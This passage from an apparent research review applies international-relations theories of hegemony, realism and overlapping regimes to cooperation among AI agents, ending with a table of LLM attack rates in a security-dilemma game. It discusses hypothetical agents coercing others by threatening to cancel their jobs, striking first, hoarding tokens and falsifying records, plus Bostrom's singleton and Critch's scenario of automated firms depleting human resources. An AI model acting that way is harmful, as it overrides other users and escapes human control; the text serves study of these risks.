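The other assumption is also doubtful because, as Keohane points out, regimes often provide benefits that members can withhold from outsiders. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and GATT's members could deny its trade benefits to countries that refused its rules. A group that can exclude those who don't contribute has less need of a hegemon to make up the shortfall.

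Keohane accepted that hegemons often help to create regimes. But if rules are easier to maintain than to create, a regime can outlast the power that founded it. Suppose the good worth 100 costs 30 in the first period but only 8 in each later one. If one of the ten equal actors provided it alone, that actor would lose 20 in the first period and need ten more periods to recover the loss. Once the good exists, though, any of them would rather pay 8 than lose its benefit of 10. A regime might therefore need a hegemon to start it but not to maintain it.

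Krasner's own theory allows for order without a hegemon. He expected many small, equally advanced states to trade openly, because all of them would gain and none would be much more vulnerable than the rest. He thought closed trade was most likely among a few very large states at different levels of development. By extension, many small, similar AI agents may need a dominant member less than a few powerful, unequal ones.

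### Dominance among AI agents

These authors wrote about states, so applying their view to AI agents is an inference. Several kinds of actor could be dominant. A model provider can retrain the agents that run on its model, raise its prices or cut off access. A platform can control the identities, payments and queues that agents need to deal with one another. A coordinating agent might have a larger budget or better information than the rest and use it to get them to accept its plan.

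Only some of these would be hegemons in the original sense. A platform that can settle disputes and suspend the loser is a central arbiter in those matters, so anarchy no longer holds there. A coordinating agent that can only offer tokens or refuse to cooperate is closer to a hegemon in the original sense, such as Britain in 1860.

On the shared computing cluster, a benevolent agent might keep a reserve of tokens and lend it to others whose jobs would otherwise fail partway through. Olson's condition suggests that it would do so unprompted if its own user had enough at stake to justify supplying the whole reserve. A coercive agent might threaten to cancel the others' jobs unless they accepted an order of priority that put its own user first. The experiment in which a single agent served every user, and did about twice as well as separate agents, tested neither case because it removed the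 rival agents.

A model provider could have a strong reason to pay for public goods, such as a shared record of agents that break agreements. It earns money from every agent that runs on its model, so it may get much of the benefit. But it would help decide what counts as a breach, and its interests may differ from those of the agents' users.

### If the dominant agent disappears

Suppose the actor with the 40% share leaves, and ten others remain that each receive 6 from the good. The good costs 30 and is still worth 60 to the group, but no member will pay for it alone. Five members splitting the cost would only break even, so at least six have to cooperate, and each of the six would pay 5 and receive 6. Hegemonic stability theory predicts that such a group will often fail to cooperate, and that its shared services will deteriorate as members stop contributing.

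A dominant AI agent may decline much faster than a dominant state. Britain lost its lead over decades, which gave others time to adjust. A provider can withdraw a model overnight, and every agent that runs on it stops or changes at once. If most agents depend on one provider, few may remain in the group that was expected to take over the rules.

Keohane's argument implies instead that the rules will survive if the remaining agents can still monitor one another and expect to keep dealing with one another. An experimenter could test the two predictions by removing the dominant agent but leaving its written rules and records in place. Continued compliance over many rounds would support Keohane. A short period of compliance would do little to distinguish the predictions, because Krasner also expected policies to continue until a crisis. The experiment would therefore need a shock, such as a sudden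 shortage of tokens, after the dominant agent was removed.

### If the dominant agent exploits the rest

In the coercive version, an order can survive exploitation because the other agents will put up with it as long as leaving or resisting would be worse for them. Suppose a platform provides services worth 60 to them and can exclude anyone who does not pay. With no alternative, they should accept any charge up to 60. If a rival platform would give them 45, the limit falls to 15. But if they would lose 20 by moving, perhaps because they would leave behind their records of good conduct, the limit rises to 35. Records that agents can take with them would therefore limit how much a dominant platform could exploit them. The platform could also falsify the records it keeps, which experimenters can study by putting a dishonest host in charge.

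An exploited population could look peaceful. Violations might be rare, and the rules might survive the arrival of new members, even while one agent took most of the gains. The evenness index that Paliskara and colleagues used would detect this imbalance, which a count of conflicts would miss. If Gilpin is right, trouble would come later, once another agent or provider grew strong enough to gain by changing the rules.

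*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it might leave people and other agents largely free while enforcing a few background conditions. Unlike a hegemon, which works under anarchy and can lose its position, a singleton ends anarchy. For Bostrom, its main attraction is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers might not.

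A singleton can form without a dominant actor. Bostrom also imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can detect breaches, the rest have a selfish reason to join. This route is closer to Keohane's account of how egoists build rules than to Kindleberger's argument for a stabiliser.

Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, by contrast, its people may emigrate, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can follow the example of better-run countries. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton last indefinitely. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form one. A platform for AI agents is far from being a singleton as long as courts can overrule its owner and its customers can leave.

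## The view that conflict persists without an arbiter

Many realists doubt that shared rules do much to restrain the actors who make them. They expect actors without a central arbiter to remain rivals, even if all would prefer to be left in peace. Kenneth Waltz gave this view its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which traced rivalry to the structure of the system rather than the character of states or their leaders. Under self-help, where each state must protect itself, competition pushes peaceful states to behave much like the rest.

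In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) derives rivalry between states from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of hurting the others, none can be certain what another intends, each wants above all to survive, and each thinks strategically about how to do so. No single assumption makes a state aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear one another and to seek more power than their rivals have. Realists disagree about whether states seek this advantage. Waltz thought they mostly try to keep the position they already hold.

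Mearsheimer expects states to cooperate fairly often, even with rivals, while they go on competing for security, so the theory does not predict constant fighting. The European powers cooperated a great deal in the forty years before 1914 and then went to war. AI agents that made many agreements and rarely clashed could therefore still fit the theory. To test it, an observer would have to see what the agents do when one of them gets a chance to gain at the others' expense.

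### Defensive steps that alarm others

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with a case in which everyone wants the same thing. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Suppose there are two hunters, and each gets 4 if both stay and 2 if both leave. If only one leaves, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 1. A hunter who thinks the partner will stay with probability p expects 3p + 1 from staying and p + 2 from leaving, so staying is better only if p is above 1/2.

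Larger groups need more trust, because one deserter spoils the hunt for everyone. With seven partners, each independently 90% likely to stay, the chance that all of them stay is only 48%. Jervis puts most weight on how much a hunter loses when let down. If an abandoned hunter would starve, so that the payoff is −5 instead of 1, p has to exceed 7/8 for staying to be the better choice. A hunter might then leave a partner who is 80% likely to stay, although both would rather catch the stag.

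States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. They often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to British ships. Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, but not what would happen if neither did.

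AI agents could get into the same trouble without weapons. Suppose four agents share a budget of 100 million tokens and each needs 20 million, so all of them can finish. One agent, worried about a shortage, claims an extra 10 million as a reserve. The others see the budget shrinking and do the same. None of them meant harm, but their claims now total 120 million, and their fear of a shortage has caused one.

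### The temptation to strike first

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

Suppose each side can restore its security by adding half of what the other side has just added. An increase of 10 then leads to a response of 5, which leads to one of 2.5, and the race stops after a total increase of 20. If each side must instead add one and a half times what the other has just added, the responses grow at every step and the race doesn't stop on its own.

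The advantage also affects what happens in a crisis. If the side that moves first will probably win, a state that expects an attack has reason to attack first, and it knows that its opponent has the same reason. In 1914, the continental armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. The navies did not believe this, because everyone knew what submarines, mines and coastal guns could do, and at the start of the war each prepared to defend itself. Trenches and machine guns soon proved the generals wrong. Jervis thinks that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

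On the shared computing cluster, attack has the advantage because an agent can't stop others from cancelling its jobs. An agent that expects interference might therefore cancel its rivals' jobs first. If jobs saved their progress every few minutes, a victim would lose little and could wait to see what the others did. Letting only a job's owner cancel it would remove the temptation to attack first. Both changes are much easier than any open to the governments of 1914, and they are well suited to experiments. Some experiments have already placed language models in a security dilemma.

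### Relative gains

Fear of attack is not the only obstacle. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misunderstood what realists say about anarchy. Keohane and others had concentrated on cheating. A state may also refuse a deal that both sides would honour, because its partner would gain more and might later use the added strength against it. Grieco expressed a state's utility as

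U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures its sensitivity to the gap. With gains of 5 and 8, the deal is worth 2 at k = 1, and the state accepts. At k = 2 it is worth −1, and the state refuses, although accepting would have left it 5 better off in absolute terms. The switch comes at k = 5/3. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, and higher between old adversaries.

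Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula does not match Grieco's own description. Grieco wrote that a state will decline an arrangement if its partners are likely to gain more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, so the state should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens after a refusal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy may join an ally that gains far more from the alliance. In the example above, a state that would end up at −3 by refusing should accept the deal worth −1.

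The parties could also divide the gains differently. Splitting the total of 13 evenly gives each side 6.5, and with no gap the value of k doesn't matter. Fearon (1998) therefore argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that relative gains block a deal only when the parties cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power and cannot credibly promise not to exploit a new advantage later. When both conditions hold, tit for tat may not help, because the weakened party can no longer retaliate effectively.

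Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains has its full effect only between two actors and weakens quickly as more join. Grieco's formula can be extended to show why by making W the average gain of all the other actors. If there is one outsider, which gains nothing from the deal, W is the average of 8 and 0, or 4, so at k = 2 the deal is worth 5 − 2(4 − 5) = 7 to the state. The state falls behind its partner but moves ahead of the outsider. If the state refuses and the outsider takes its place, the other two gain 8 and 5 while the state gains nothing, an outcome worth −13 to it.

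Grieco objected, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows. Averaging assumes that a state worries about all the others equally, but some states have one main rival. Suppose instead that a state places a share w of its concern on its partner and gives no weight to gaps in its own favour. At k = 2 the deal is then worth 5 − 6w, so the state still accepts unless w is above 5/6.

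By extension, relative gains should matter little among thousands of small AI agents with no particular rival. They could matter a great deal if two companies supplied most of the agents and each cared mainly about staying ahead of the other. The two companies might refuse useful deals and still avoid open conflict. Waltz thought a system with two great powers was more stable than one with several, partly because each of the two powers knows which rival to watch.

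### Rules as a mirror of power

The realist Mearsheimer argues that the strongest states design international rules and organisations to keep or increase their share of power, so the rules largely reflect the existing balance of power and have little effect of their own. He credits the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than NATO itself, with keeping the peace in Europe during the Cold War. Realists argued that once the Soviet Union was gone, NATO would have to disappear or reorganise around the new distribution of power.

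NATO did not disappear, and its membership has since doubled from 16 to 32. Realists can say that it reconstituted itself around American power, while institutionalists can say that it survived because its members already had an organisation that worked. The prediction allowed for both survival and collapse, so the alliance's history can't show which explanation is right.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, asked why governments would invest so much in institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer had attributed this investment to American policymakers' hostility towards realism. Keohane and Martin replied that his explanation fits poorly with a theory in which structure, not ideology, drives what states do. Realists and institutionalists may be closer than this exchange suggests. Jervis (1999) argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that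 they disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary, given what states want.

Researchers can separate the effects of rules from those of power more cleanly among AI agents than historians can among states. They can build many groups with the same models, budgets and permissions, and randomly assign different written rules to each group. If rules only reflect power, the groups should come to behave similarly. If the groups keep behaving differently even when some agents would gain by abandoning the rules, the rules have an effect of their own.

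### Hard bargaining over a long future

Fearon raises a difficulty that does not depend on fear or relative gains. States have to choose an agreement before they can keep one, and there are usually many possible versions. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. One prefers x and the other prefers y, but both would rather have either than none. Each waits for the other to give in and bears a cost per period while it waits, written c₁ for one and c₂ for the other. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under those terms. The discount rate r measures how little they care about later payoffs, so a small r corresponds to a δ close to 1. In the equilibria where delay can occur, if neither gives in at once,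 the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Suppose two states gain a total of 1 per period from cooperating, can split it 60–40 or 40–60, and each lose 0.1 per period without a deal. If they discount future payoffs at rate r, they take 0.2/r periods on average to agree, which is two periods at r = 0.1 and twenty at r = 0.01. Now suppose that cheating yields 1.5 per period until the other state notices. The states can sustain either deal as long as detection takes no more than about 0.37/r periods, which is 3.7 periods at the higher rate and 37 at the lower. Reducing r by a factor of ten therefore lets them tolerate monitoring that is ten times slower, but it also makes the dispute over terms last ten times as long.

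Deadlines, by contrast, leave less to gain by waiting for a better deal, although a known last round also undermines enforcement, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. Having more parties can also help, because the others may go ahead without the one holding out. France and Germany threatened to do this to Britain during the talks on the Single European Act, a treaty on the European Community's internal market.

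The arms race of the 1950s fits the model. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time, which would favour cooperation in a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, nevertheless argued in 1955 against giving up bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Fearon cautions that the record of negotiations may make haggling look more important than it is, compared with fear of cheating, because governments rarely negotiate seriously over deals they think they could never enforce.

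AI agents might hold out especially long when bargaining, because an agent does not get tired and its owner may not notice the harm from a delay until morning. Fearon's argument implies that agents should find it hardest to agree on rules they expect to last. They might agree sooner on an order of priority for one night, but they would then have less reason to keep to it, because less future cooperation would depend on it.

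### What actors take one another to be

Alexander Wendt accepted that states live under anarchy but denied that rivalry follows from it. In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), he argued that a state's conduct depends on how it sees other states. British missiles meant something different to the United States than Soviet missiles did, although both could have reached American cities.

On this account, such understandings grow out of interaction. Two actors who have never met have no grounds for assuming the worst. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and after many exchanges each has a settled view of the other and of itself. They may become enemies, egoists indifferent to each other's safety, or members of a community who treat a threat to one as a threat to all. Anarchy is compatible with all three outcomes. But hostility is hard to undo once it has set in,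 because each side's precautions seem to confirm the other's suspicions.

The obvious realist reply is Mearsheimer's third assumption. A state can misjudge another's intentions, or those intentions can change, and the mistake may be fatal. Wendt conceded that one predatory state can force others to arm, but thought a group that already saw itself as a community might defend its members together. The realist worry is stronger in one respect among AI agents, since an owner can change an agent's instructions or model overnight while its name stays the same. A long record of friendly dealings would then be weak evidence of what the agent will do next.

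Anthropic's August 2026 experiments are some evidence against a purely structural view. Claude Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce in a conflict that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents mostly settled by force or left unsettled. The situation was the same, so the difference must come from the models. But in each episode the agents were copies of one another, and losing a dispute over software is much less serious than the destruction realists have in mind.

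The theories differ more sharply about agents trained on different values. Waltz's argument implies that the difference in values should matter little, because agents with the same values but different owners would also have to protect themselves. But by Jervis's reasoning, incompatible values should make each side warier, because an agent loses less by being dominated if the winner wants much the same things. By Wendt's reasoning, the agents' beliefs about one another should matter more than their values.

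An experimenter could test this by telling agents with the same values that their values differ, and telling agents with different values that their values are alike. It would support Wendt if conflict depends on what the agents were told, and Jervis if conflict rises with the actual difference in values once the agents have had time to discover it. Simulated towns whose residents run on several models would suit this test.

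### Conflict and competitive ruin among AI systems

Some AI risk researchers expect this kind of conflict from AI agents, though they seldom mention realism. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goal. They list three main settings for conflict: social dilemmas such as the overuse of a shared resource, military uses, and coercion and extortion. AI systems already recommend actions to commanders in battle, so the fear of a first strike could apply literally to AI agents.

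Hammond and colleagues suggest remedies that include keeping humans in the loop and limiting agents' power to commit themselves. But they expect agents that act autonomously to have an advantage over systems that wait for a person, so an owner who keeps a human in charge may lose business to one who does not. A limit on commitment that prevents extortion may also prevent useful agreements, because an agent that can bind itself to carry out a threat can also bind itself to keep a promise.

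AI researcher Andrew Critch extends the argument about competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). A multipolar failure is a disaster that results from many AI systems interacting, with no single system in control. In one scenario, companies automate their management one after another because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, faster than people can follow. Nobody can safely withdraw, and the companies gradually use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

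Like Waltz, Critch locates the cause in the structure of competition. Replacing one company's AI system with a more scrupulous one would not help much, because a less scrupulous competitor would take over its business. But the companies could ruin everyone outside their arrangement without fighting each other, while honouring their contracts and keeping a stable set of rules among themselves. Measures of conflict among the agents would not detect this failure.

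One objection is that AI managers who really served their owners would see the danger and help them negotiate a limit, since the owners need water and farmland too. That would make Critch's outcome much less likely. But good advice might not be enough. Fearon's model suggests that companies that all wanted a limit could still hold out over which should cut back most, and go on using up the water while they argued.

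## The view that rules will be many and overlapping

Keohane, Krasner and Mearsheimer disagreed about how much regimes matter, but mostly examined one regime at a time. Governments have since made so many agreements that a new one often overlaps with older ones. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, call the result a regime complex, meaning several partly overlapping regimes for one subject, with none ranked above the others.

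Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, treat the lack of a ranking among rules as the key feature of regime complexity. If two laws conflict within a country, a court or the legislature can decide which one applies. But a trade treaty and an environmental treaty have equal standing in international law, and states have no agreed way to rank them. On this view, actors will therefore make plenty of rules without settling on one set, and will keep arguing over where they overlap.

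### Five regimes for plant genes

For most of history, anyone could take seeds or cuttings from another country's plants and breed from them, a principle later called the common heritage of mankind. During the twentieth century, governments largely replaced it with property rights. Raustiala and Victor distinguish raw genetic resources, such as a wild flower with an undiscovered useful gene, from worked ones, such as a drug or crop developed from that flower. Seed companies wanted rights over worked resources, and genetic engineering made those rights far more valuable from the 1970s. Developing countries held many of the raw resources but received little for them, and they had to pay for the products.

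Five international regimes came to cover the subject.

| Regime | Main rule on plant genes | Who dominated it |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV, a 1961 convention on new plant varieties | Members must recognise breeders' rights over new varieties | Plant breeders |
| The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | From 1983, all plant genes are common heritage; from 1991, states have sovereign rights over their own | Agriculture ministries |
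| CGIAR, a network of crop research centres | Gene banks are open to all | Crop researchers |
| The Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992 | States control access to their genetic resources, and users should share the benefits | Environment ministries |
| TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, 1994 | Members must protect plant varieties, by patents or by a special system of their own | Trade negotiators and intellectual property lawyers |

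The biodiversity convention and the World Trade Organization had mostly the same member states, but their rules diverged because governments sent officials from different ministries to each.

### Choosing a forum and provoking a clash

Actors in a regime complex can take their case to the forum that suits them, which is called forum shopping. Developing countries went to the FAO, which was open to all states and where they were strong. In 1983 they obtained a declaration that both raw and worked genetic resources were common heritage. The United States went to the trade talks, where it could link intellectual property to access to its market, and obtained TRIPS. The American victory had much more effect, because TRIPS came with the WTO's system for settling disputes, while the FAO declaration was not binding and eight industrialised countries entered reservations.

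A state can also try to force a renegotiation by writing a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency. The 1983 declaration challenged the breeders' rights in UPOV, and language in the biodiversity convention could subordinate intellectual property to conservation and development. The tactic works because diplomats treat a contradiction between laws as a problem to fix.

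To prevent a clash between treaties, negotiators often add a savings clause, which states that the new treaty leaves duties under an older one intact. In the late 1990s, the negotiators of a protocol on trade in genetically engineered organisms bargained hard over such a clause, which was meant to protect the WTO's rules. Lawyers disagree about whether these clauses work.

Many conflicts between rules are settled in practice, without a ruling on which law comes first. CGIAR's gene banks had always shared their samples freely, but the biodiversity convention gave states control over access. The banks tried ignoring the convention, which infuriated developing countries. They also tried separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but this was expensive. A modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains, so working out how much each country had contributed was nearly impossible.

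After about a decade of such attempts, governments agreed on a treaty in 2002 that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a shared pool. Those who sell products bred from the pool must pay part of their profits into a fund for conservation. Raustiala and Victor think this sequence is typical of regime complexes, in which the parties start with vague or contradictory rules, try the easiest fixes first, and write new law as a last resort.

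A realist could reply that property rights, which the United States wanted, prevailed almost everywhere. Developing countries had changed their minds by 1991, after coming to believe that their forests might contain valuable genes. Raustiala and Victor themselves attribute the shift mainly to the rising value of the genes. The overlapping regimes shaped the details and exceptions, such as the shared pool, more than the general direction.

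### Gains and costs

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that governments can expect a single comprehensive regime only if nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad area. Climate policy does not meet that condition. It also combines several problems, including cutting emissions, paying poorer countries to take part and developing new technology, which call for different rules and attract different supporters. Keohane and Victor accept that an effective and legitimate single regime would probably be better than a regime complex, but they do not think governments could agree on one.

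A single regime can also be hard to repair. Under the UN's climate agreements, rich countries could earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Keohane and Victor cite studies suggesting that perhaps two-thirds or more of these credits did not represent real cuts, and they would let groups of countries set stricter rules of their own and compete on the quality of their credits. The regime's procedures also kept Kazakhstan out of the group of countries that could trade in the carbon markets, though it tried for over a decade to join.

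Several regimes can try different rules at once. Suppose each design for a rule has a 30% chance of working. If five regimes each try an independent design, the chance that at least one works rises to 83%. The gain would be smaller if five groups of near-identical AI agents wrote the rules, because their designs might all share the same flaw. The gain also depends on someone being able to tell which design worked.

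The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of regimes. Five regimes form ten pairs that might conflict, while ten regimes form 45. Alter and Raustiala add that a government can excuse breaking one rule by pointing to another, and that institutions can blame one another when all of them fail. Keohane and Victor warn that forum shopping could lead to a race to the bottom.

Complexity also puts small actors at a disadvantage. Suppose an owner of AI agents must spend $10 to learn the rules of each of four forums, and choosing the best forum then earns an extra $1 per agent. An owner with 1,000 agents would gain $960 after costs, but an owner with 20 agents would lose $20. AI may reduce this disadvantage, since an agent can read a long specification in seconds. But getting a specification changed may still require staff who can attend committees for months.

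Scholars disagree about who gains overall from having more forums. Alter and Raustiala quote Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who argue that it helps powerful states, because they can threaten to leave any forum that refuses their demands. Other scholars think experts, officials and campaign groups can use the extra forums to get around powerful opponents. The plant case gives some support to both views. Developing countries found forums that would adopt their language, but the United States found the one that could enforce its rules.

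Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging a regime complex: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clarity of rules, political durability, and fit with scientific knowledge. They think the climate complex of 1997–2008 did poorly on all six. In the published version of their paper (2011), they saw little reason to expect the complex then emerging to cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees. A complex may therefore be the best arrangement actors can agree on and still fail to protect the resource they share.

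### Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-government

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom was more hopeful about many centres of authority. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities. They found no case in which a large central force did better across the board than smaller forces serving similar neighbourhoods, although some services, such as crime laboratories, worked better on a large scale. Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric, meaning that several independent centres make decisions for the same area and may compete or cooperate.

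In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom asked how people manage common-pool resources without private ownership or state control. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, had fought over the best fishing sites until they worked out a system in the 1970s. Each September they drew lots for named sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone had a turn at the best sites. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisher due at a good site would notice anyone else using it.

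Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with failed ones and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. The shared computing cluster that Paliskara and colleagues studied meets only some of them.

| Ostrom's condition | On the cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Met: the budget and the users are fixed |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what users take to what they contribute | Partly met: there is a rate limit, but no rule about urgency |
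| Users can help change the rules | Partly met: agents can agree on extra rules by message |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Partly met: a log records who cancelled each job |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches | Missing from the written policy |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Missing, apart from messages between the agents |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | Met: the policy leaves most matters open |
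| In larger systems, several layers of organisation | Missing, but four users may not need them |

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found the conditions well supported. But most of the evidence comes from people who lived near one another for years and often expected their children to use the same resource. AI agents that meet for one night may need more formal rules to get the same result.

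A polycentric order can have an arbiter, but a regime complex has no agreed way to rank its rules. The American police forces were subject to the same courts, and Ostrom's conditions include a way to settle disputes. AI platforms subject to one country's courts would resemble those police forces, while platforms in several countries could be closer to a regime complex.

### Protocols for AI agents in late 2026

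AI agents that work for different companies already meet under published protocols, which mostly cover four functions.

| Function | Main protocols | Who started or runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and data | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic introduced it in 2024; the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it |
| Messages between agents | Agent2Agent (A2A); Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Google released A2A in 2025, and the same foundation now hosts it; ANP is a separate project |
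| Identity | Agent Name Service (ANS); ANP's decentralised identifiers; ERC-8004 | The Linux Foundation hosts ANS; ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain |
| Payment | x402; Agent Payments Protocol (AP2); Agentic Commerce Protocol | Coinbase started x402, Google started AP2, and OpenAI and Stripe started the third |

MCP and A2A do different jobs. MCP connects an agent to tools and databases. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents can read the card and delegate tasks to it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services.

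Control over these protocols is becoming concentrated. IBM's rival message protocol merged into A2A in 2025, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), it grew from three projects in December 2025 to ten in October 2026, with new contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. In a separate announcement the same day, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) put its membership at 305 organisations.

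Agent identity is less settled. ANS ties an agent's name to the domain name system that websites already use. The Linux Foundation announced that ANS became one of its projects on 10 November 2026, with the support of eleven organisations. ANP instead relies on decentralised identifiers, and ERC-8004 on a blockchain. Some of these systems are starting to connect. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, runs an agent directory that can verify ANS identities.

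Payment protocols overlap too. x402 lets agents make very small payments to one another for services. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists Coinbase, Cloudflare, Google, Visa, Amazon's cloud division and Stripe among x402's backers. AP2 mainly serves to prove that a user authorised a purchase, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent check out at a merchant. Several companies back more than one of these protocols, which suggests that they see them as partly complementary or do not yet know which will win.

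### Technical standards or a regime complex?

MCP and A2A are mostly technical standards, which solve coordination problems such as choosing a shared message format. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version of MCP as a break with the earlier standard, so developers also have to coordinate on when to switch. Alter and Raustiala think the concept of a regime complex is generally unnecessary for simple coordination of this kind, such as air traffic control.

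The two protocols also supply few of the norms and rules that a regime needs, because they specify little about how agents should treat one another. A2A lets one agent delegate a task to another, but it does not make the second agent's promise to do the task well more credible.

Ruan reaches a similar conclusion about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and the services around it. Ruan used a checklist of 64 functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons and found public evidence for at most 19% of them, or 17% to 30% under different assumptions. The figure depends heavily on the checklist. But Ruan found much technical infrastructure and almost no active governance, and saw the same pattern in MCP, A2A and x402.

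The rules that states make about AI are a clearer example of a regime complex. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory of 154 initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. It finds no central institution above these initiatives. The rules concern what people, companies and governments may do with AI, so they are not evidence that AI agents have made rules among themselves.

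A regime complex for agents is most likely to develop around payment and identity, because interests conflict there. Card networks let a buyer dispute a charge, but a completed transfer of digital currency generally cannot be reversed. A buyer's agent should therefore prefer cards, and a seller's agent digital currency. If a marketplace also promised refunds, its rules could contradict those of the payment system, and the agents would have to work out which rule applied.

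Overlapping identity systems could undermine reputation. In the earlier model with δ = 0.8, news of a defection had to reach at least 62.5% of later partners for steady cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose an agent's partners are spread evenly over three identity systems that do not share records. If the agent defects in one system, only a third of its later partners can find out, so defection is the better choice. If two of the systems share complete and accurate records, news of a defection in either reaches two-thirds of later partners, slightly more than the required 62.5%. Sharing identities without sharing records of conduct would not help.

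If the theory carries over to AI agents, agents that can choose among forums should pick the one whose rules favour their owners, and owners with more resources should gain more from the choice. Agents should also settle contradictions between rules case by case before they write a general rule. Experimenters could test this by giving some populations a single rule set and others several overlapping ones, with the same models and payoffs. The rules would have to include some that agents are tempted to break, to distinguish a regime complex from a mere choice of formats.

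## Do repeated dealings, reputation and talk sustain cooperation among AI agents?

Institutionalists and realists disagree about whether future dealings, reputation and talk can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. Most experiments that test this on AI agents use small games played for points. This makes the results easy to compare with the theory, but it leaves out much of what agents do at work.

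### Fear of a first strike

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) put GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini into a security dilemma of the kind Jervis described. In each period, two agents running on the same model chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods, but the agents did not know about the ten-period limit.

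Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Two agents, unknown end | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
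| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

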